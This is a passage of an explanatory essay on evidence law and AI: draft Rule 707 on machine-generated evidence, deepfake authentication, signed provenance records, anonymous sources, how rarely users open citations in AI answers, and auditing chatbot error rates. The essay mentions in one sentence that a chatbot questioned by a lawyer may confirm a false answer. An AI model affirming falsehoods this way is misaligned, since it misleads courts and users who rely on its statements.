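The rule is not in force, and the committee above it decided in June not to act for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

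Furman explains that the committee did not extend the hearsay rule because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could type questions to a chatbot, but it may confirm a false answer, and the company may have replaced the version that gave the answer. The draft's notes list what a court should examine instead, and most of the items correspond roughly to questions for a human witness.

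| Question for a witness | What a court could examine for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Could you see properly? | Whether the input and training data suit this case |
| How often are you right about this? | Tests in similar circumstances |
| Have you ever said something different? | What records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output |
| Who is paying you? | Evaluations by people independent of the developer |
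| How do you know? | Information about how and why the system works |

The notes say that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert could overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting test results that show a low error rate. That seems sensible, since a good record can justify belief in a machine that nobody fully understands. The notes also suggest warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

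Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the hearsay exceptions to decide which ones to admit. This would cover more than Rule 707, which applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. For example, Bellin's proposal would cover a chatbot's statement that a council voted 7–4, while Rule 707 probably would not. But courts developed the exceptions for people, and an exception based on how people behave may not be a good guide to software.

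The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which concerns who or what made the evidence. To start an inquiry, a party challenging a video would need evidence that AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft back too. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

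### Signatures and secret sources

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign a particular file, but not that the file's contents are true. If Lee's agency had signed the wire report, the signature would have been valid even though the vote count was wrong. A camera can also sign a genuine photo of a staged scene.

Even the evidence of origin can fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. An attacker who stole a newspaper's signing key could sign anything in the newspaper's name until someone noticed.

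A provenance record must also omit some sources. A council employee who reveals that officials hid a safety report could lose their job if their name is published. Other details, such as the time and place of a photo, can also identify them. Marchal and colleagues warn that people could use provenance data for surveillance.

A newspaper can publish a partial record, saying that the source works for the council and saw the report, and that an editor confirmed both. It can keep the source's name in a sealed note and publish a hash of the note with a long random number mixed in. In a dispute, a court could open the note and check that nobody had changed it. Without the random number, anyone could hash the names of all the council's employees and see which one matched.

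Readers would still have to take the editor's word for who the source was. They also couldn't tell whether two newspapers with anonymous sources had spoken to the same person. An auditor with access to both sealed notes could tell readers without revealing any names, but rival newspapers might well refuse to take part.

### When readers don't open the links

A detailed record may seem pointless if nobody looks at it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, Press Gazette, July 2026) reports a UK Ipsos survey that asked people whether they would click on at least one news link in an AI answer.

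| Where the answer appeared | Would click at least one link |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26% |
| Google search with an AI Overview | 34% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |

The survey was part of a study for a British publishers' association, which has an interest in showing that AI companies take its members' readers. But the true figures may be even lower, because people do not always do what they say they would. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes data from 900 American adults who shared their browsing activity. According to VideoWeek (2025), they clicked on a link in the AI summary in 1% of the searches that produced a summary. The two results are not directly comparable, since the British figures are for people and Pew's is for searches, many of which may have been trivial.

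In a separate experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to use Google with or without AI Overviews (MediaCat's *Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*). With Overviews, clicks from ordinary results to other sites fell by 39.8%, ProMarket reports. This suggests that many people stop at the summary, though it does not measure how they use citations.

People who don't open a link may still be influenced by it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a second Press Gazette article, reports that trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the news brand it cited, about 25% when they were neutral, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Reeves also reports that about a third of those who completely trusted the source felt no need to click. A respected name can therefore make people believe a claim that the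 cited page does not support.

Before anyone sees the answer, software can open every cited page, compare it with the sentence citing it, and remove citations that fail the check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and the checker catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It removes 180 bad citations and 40 good ones. Of the 780 that remain, 20 are unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 20% to about 2.6%.

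In practice the improvement may be smaller, because a checker built on a similar model may misread the same pages in the same way. The checker would also have passed the sentence about the library. Finding that mistake required tracing the newspaper reports back to the wire report and comparing it with the minutes, which might take a person half an hour.

Nobody can trace every answer, but auditors can trace a sample. If they trace 400 randomly chosen answers and find that 20 are wrong, the error rate for all answers is probably between about 3% and 7%. The precision is about the same whether the chatbot gave 100,000 answers that month or 100 million. Tracing the sampled answers is practical only if the company has kept its records. The auditors also have to choose the sample themselves, because the company could otherwise pick answers it had already checked.
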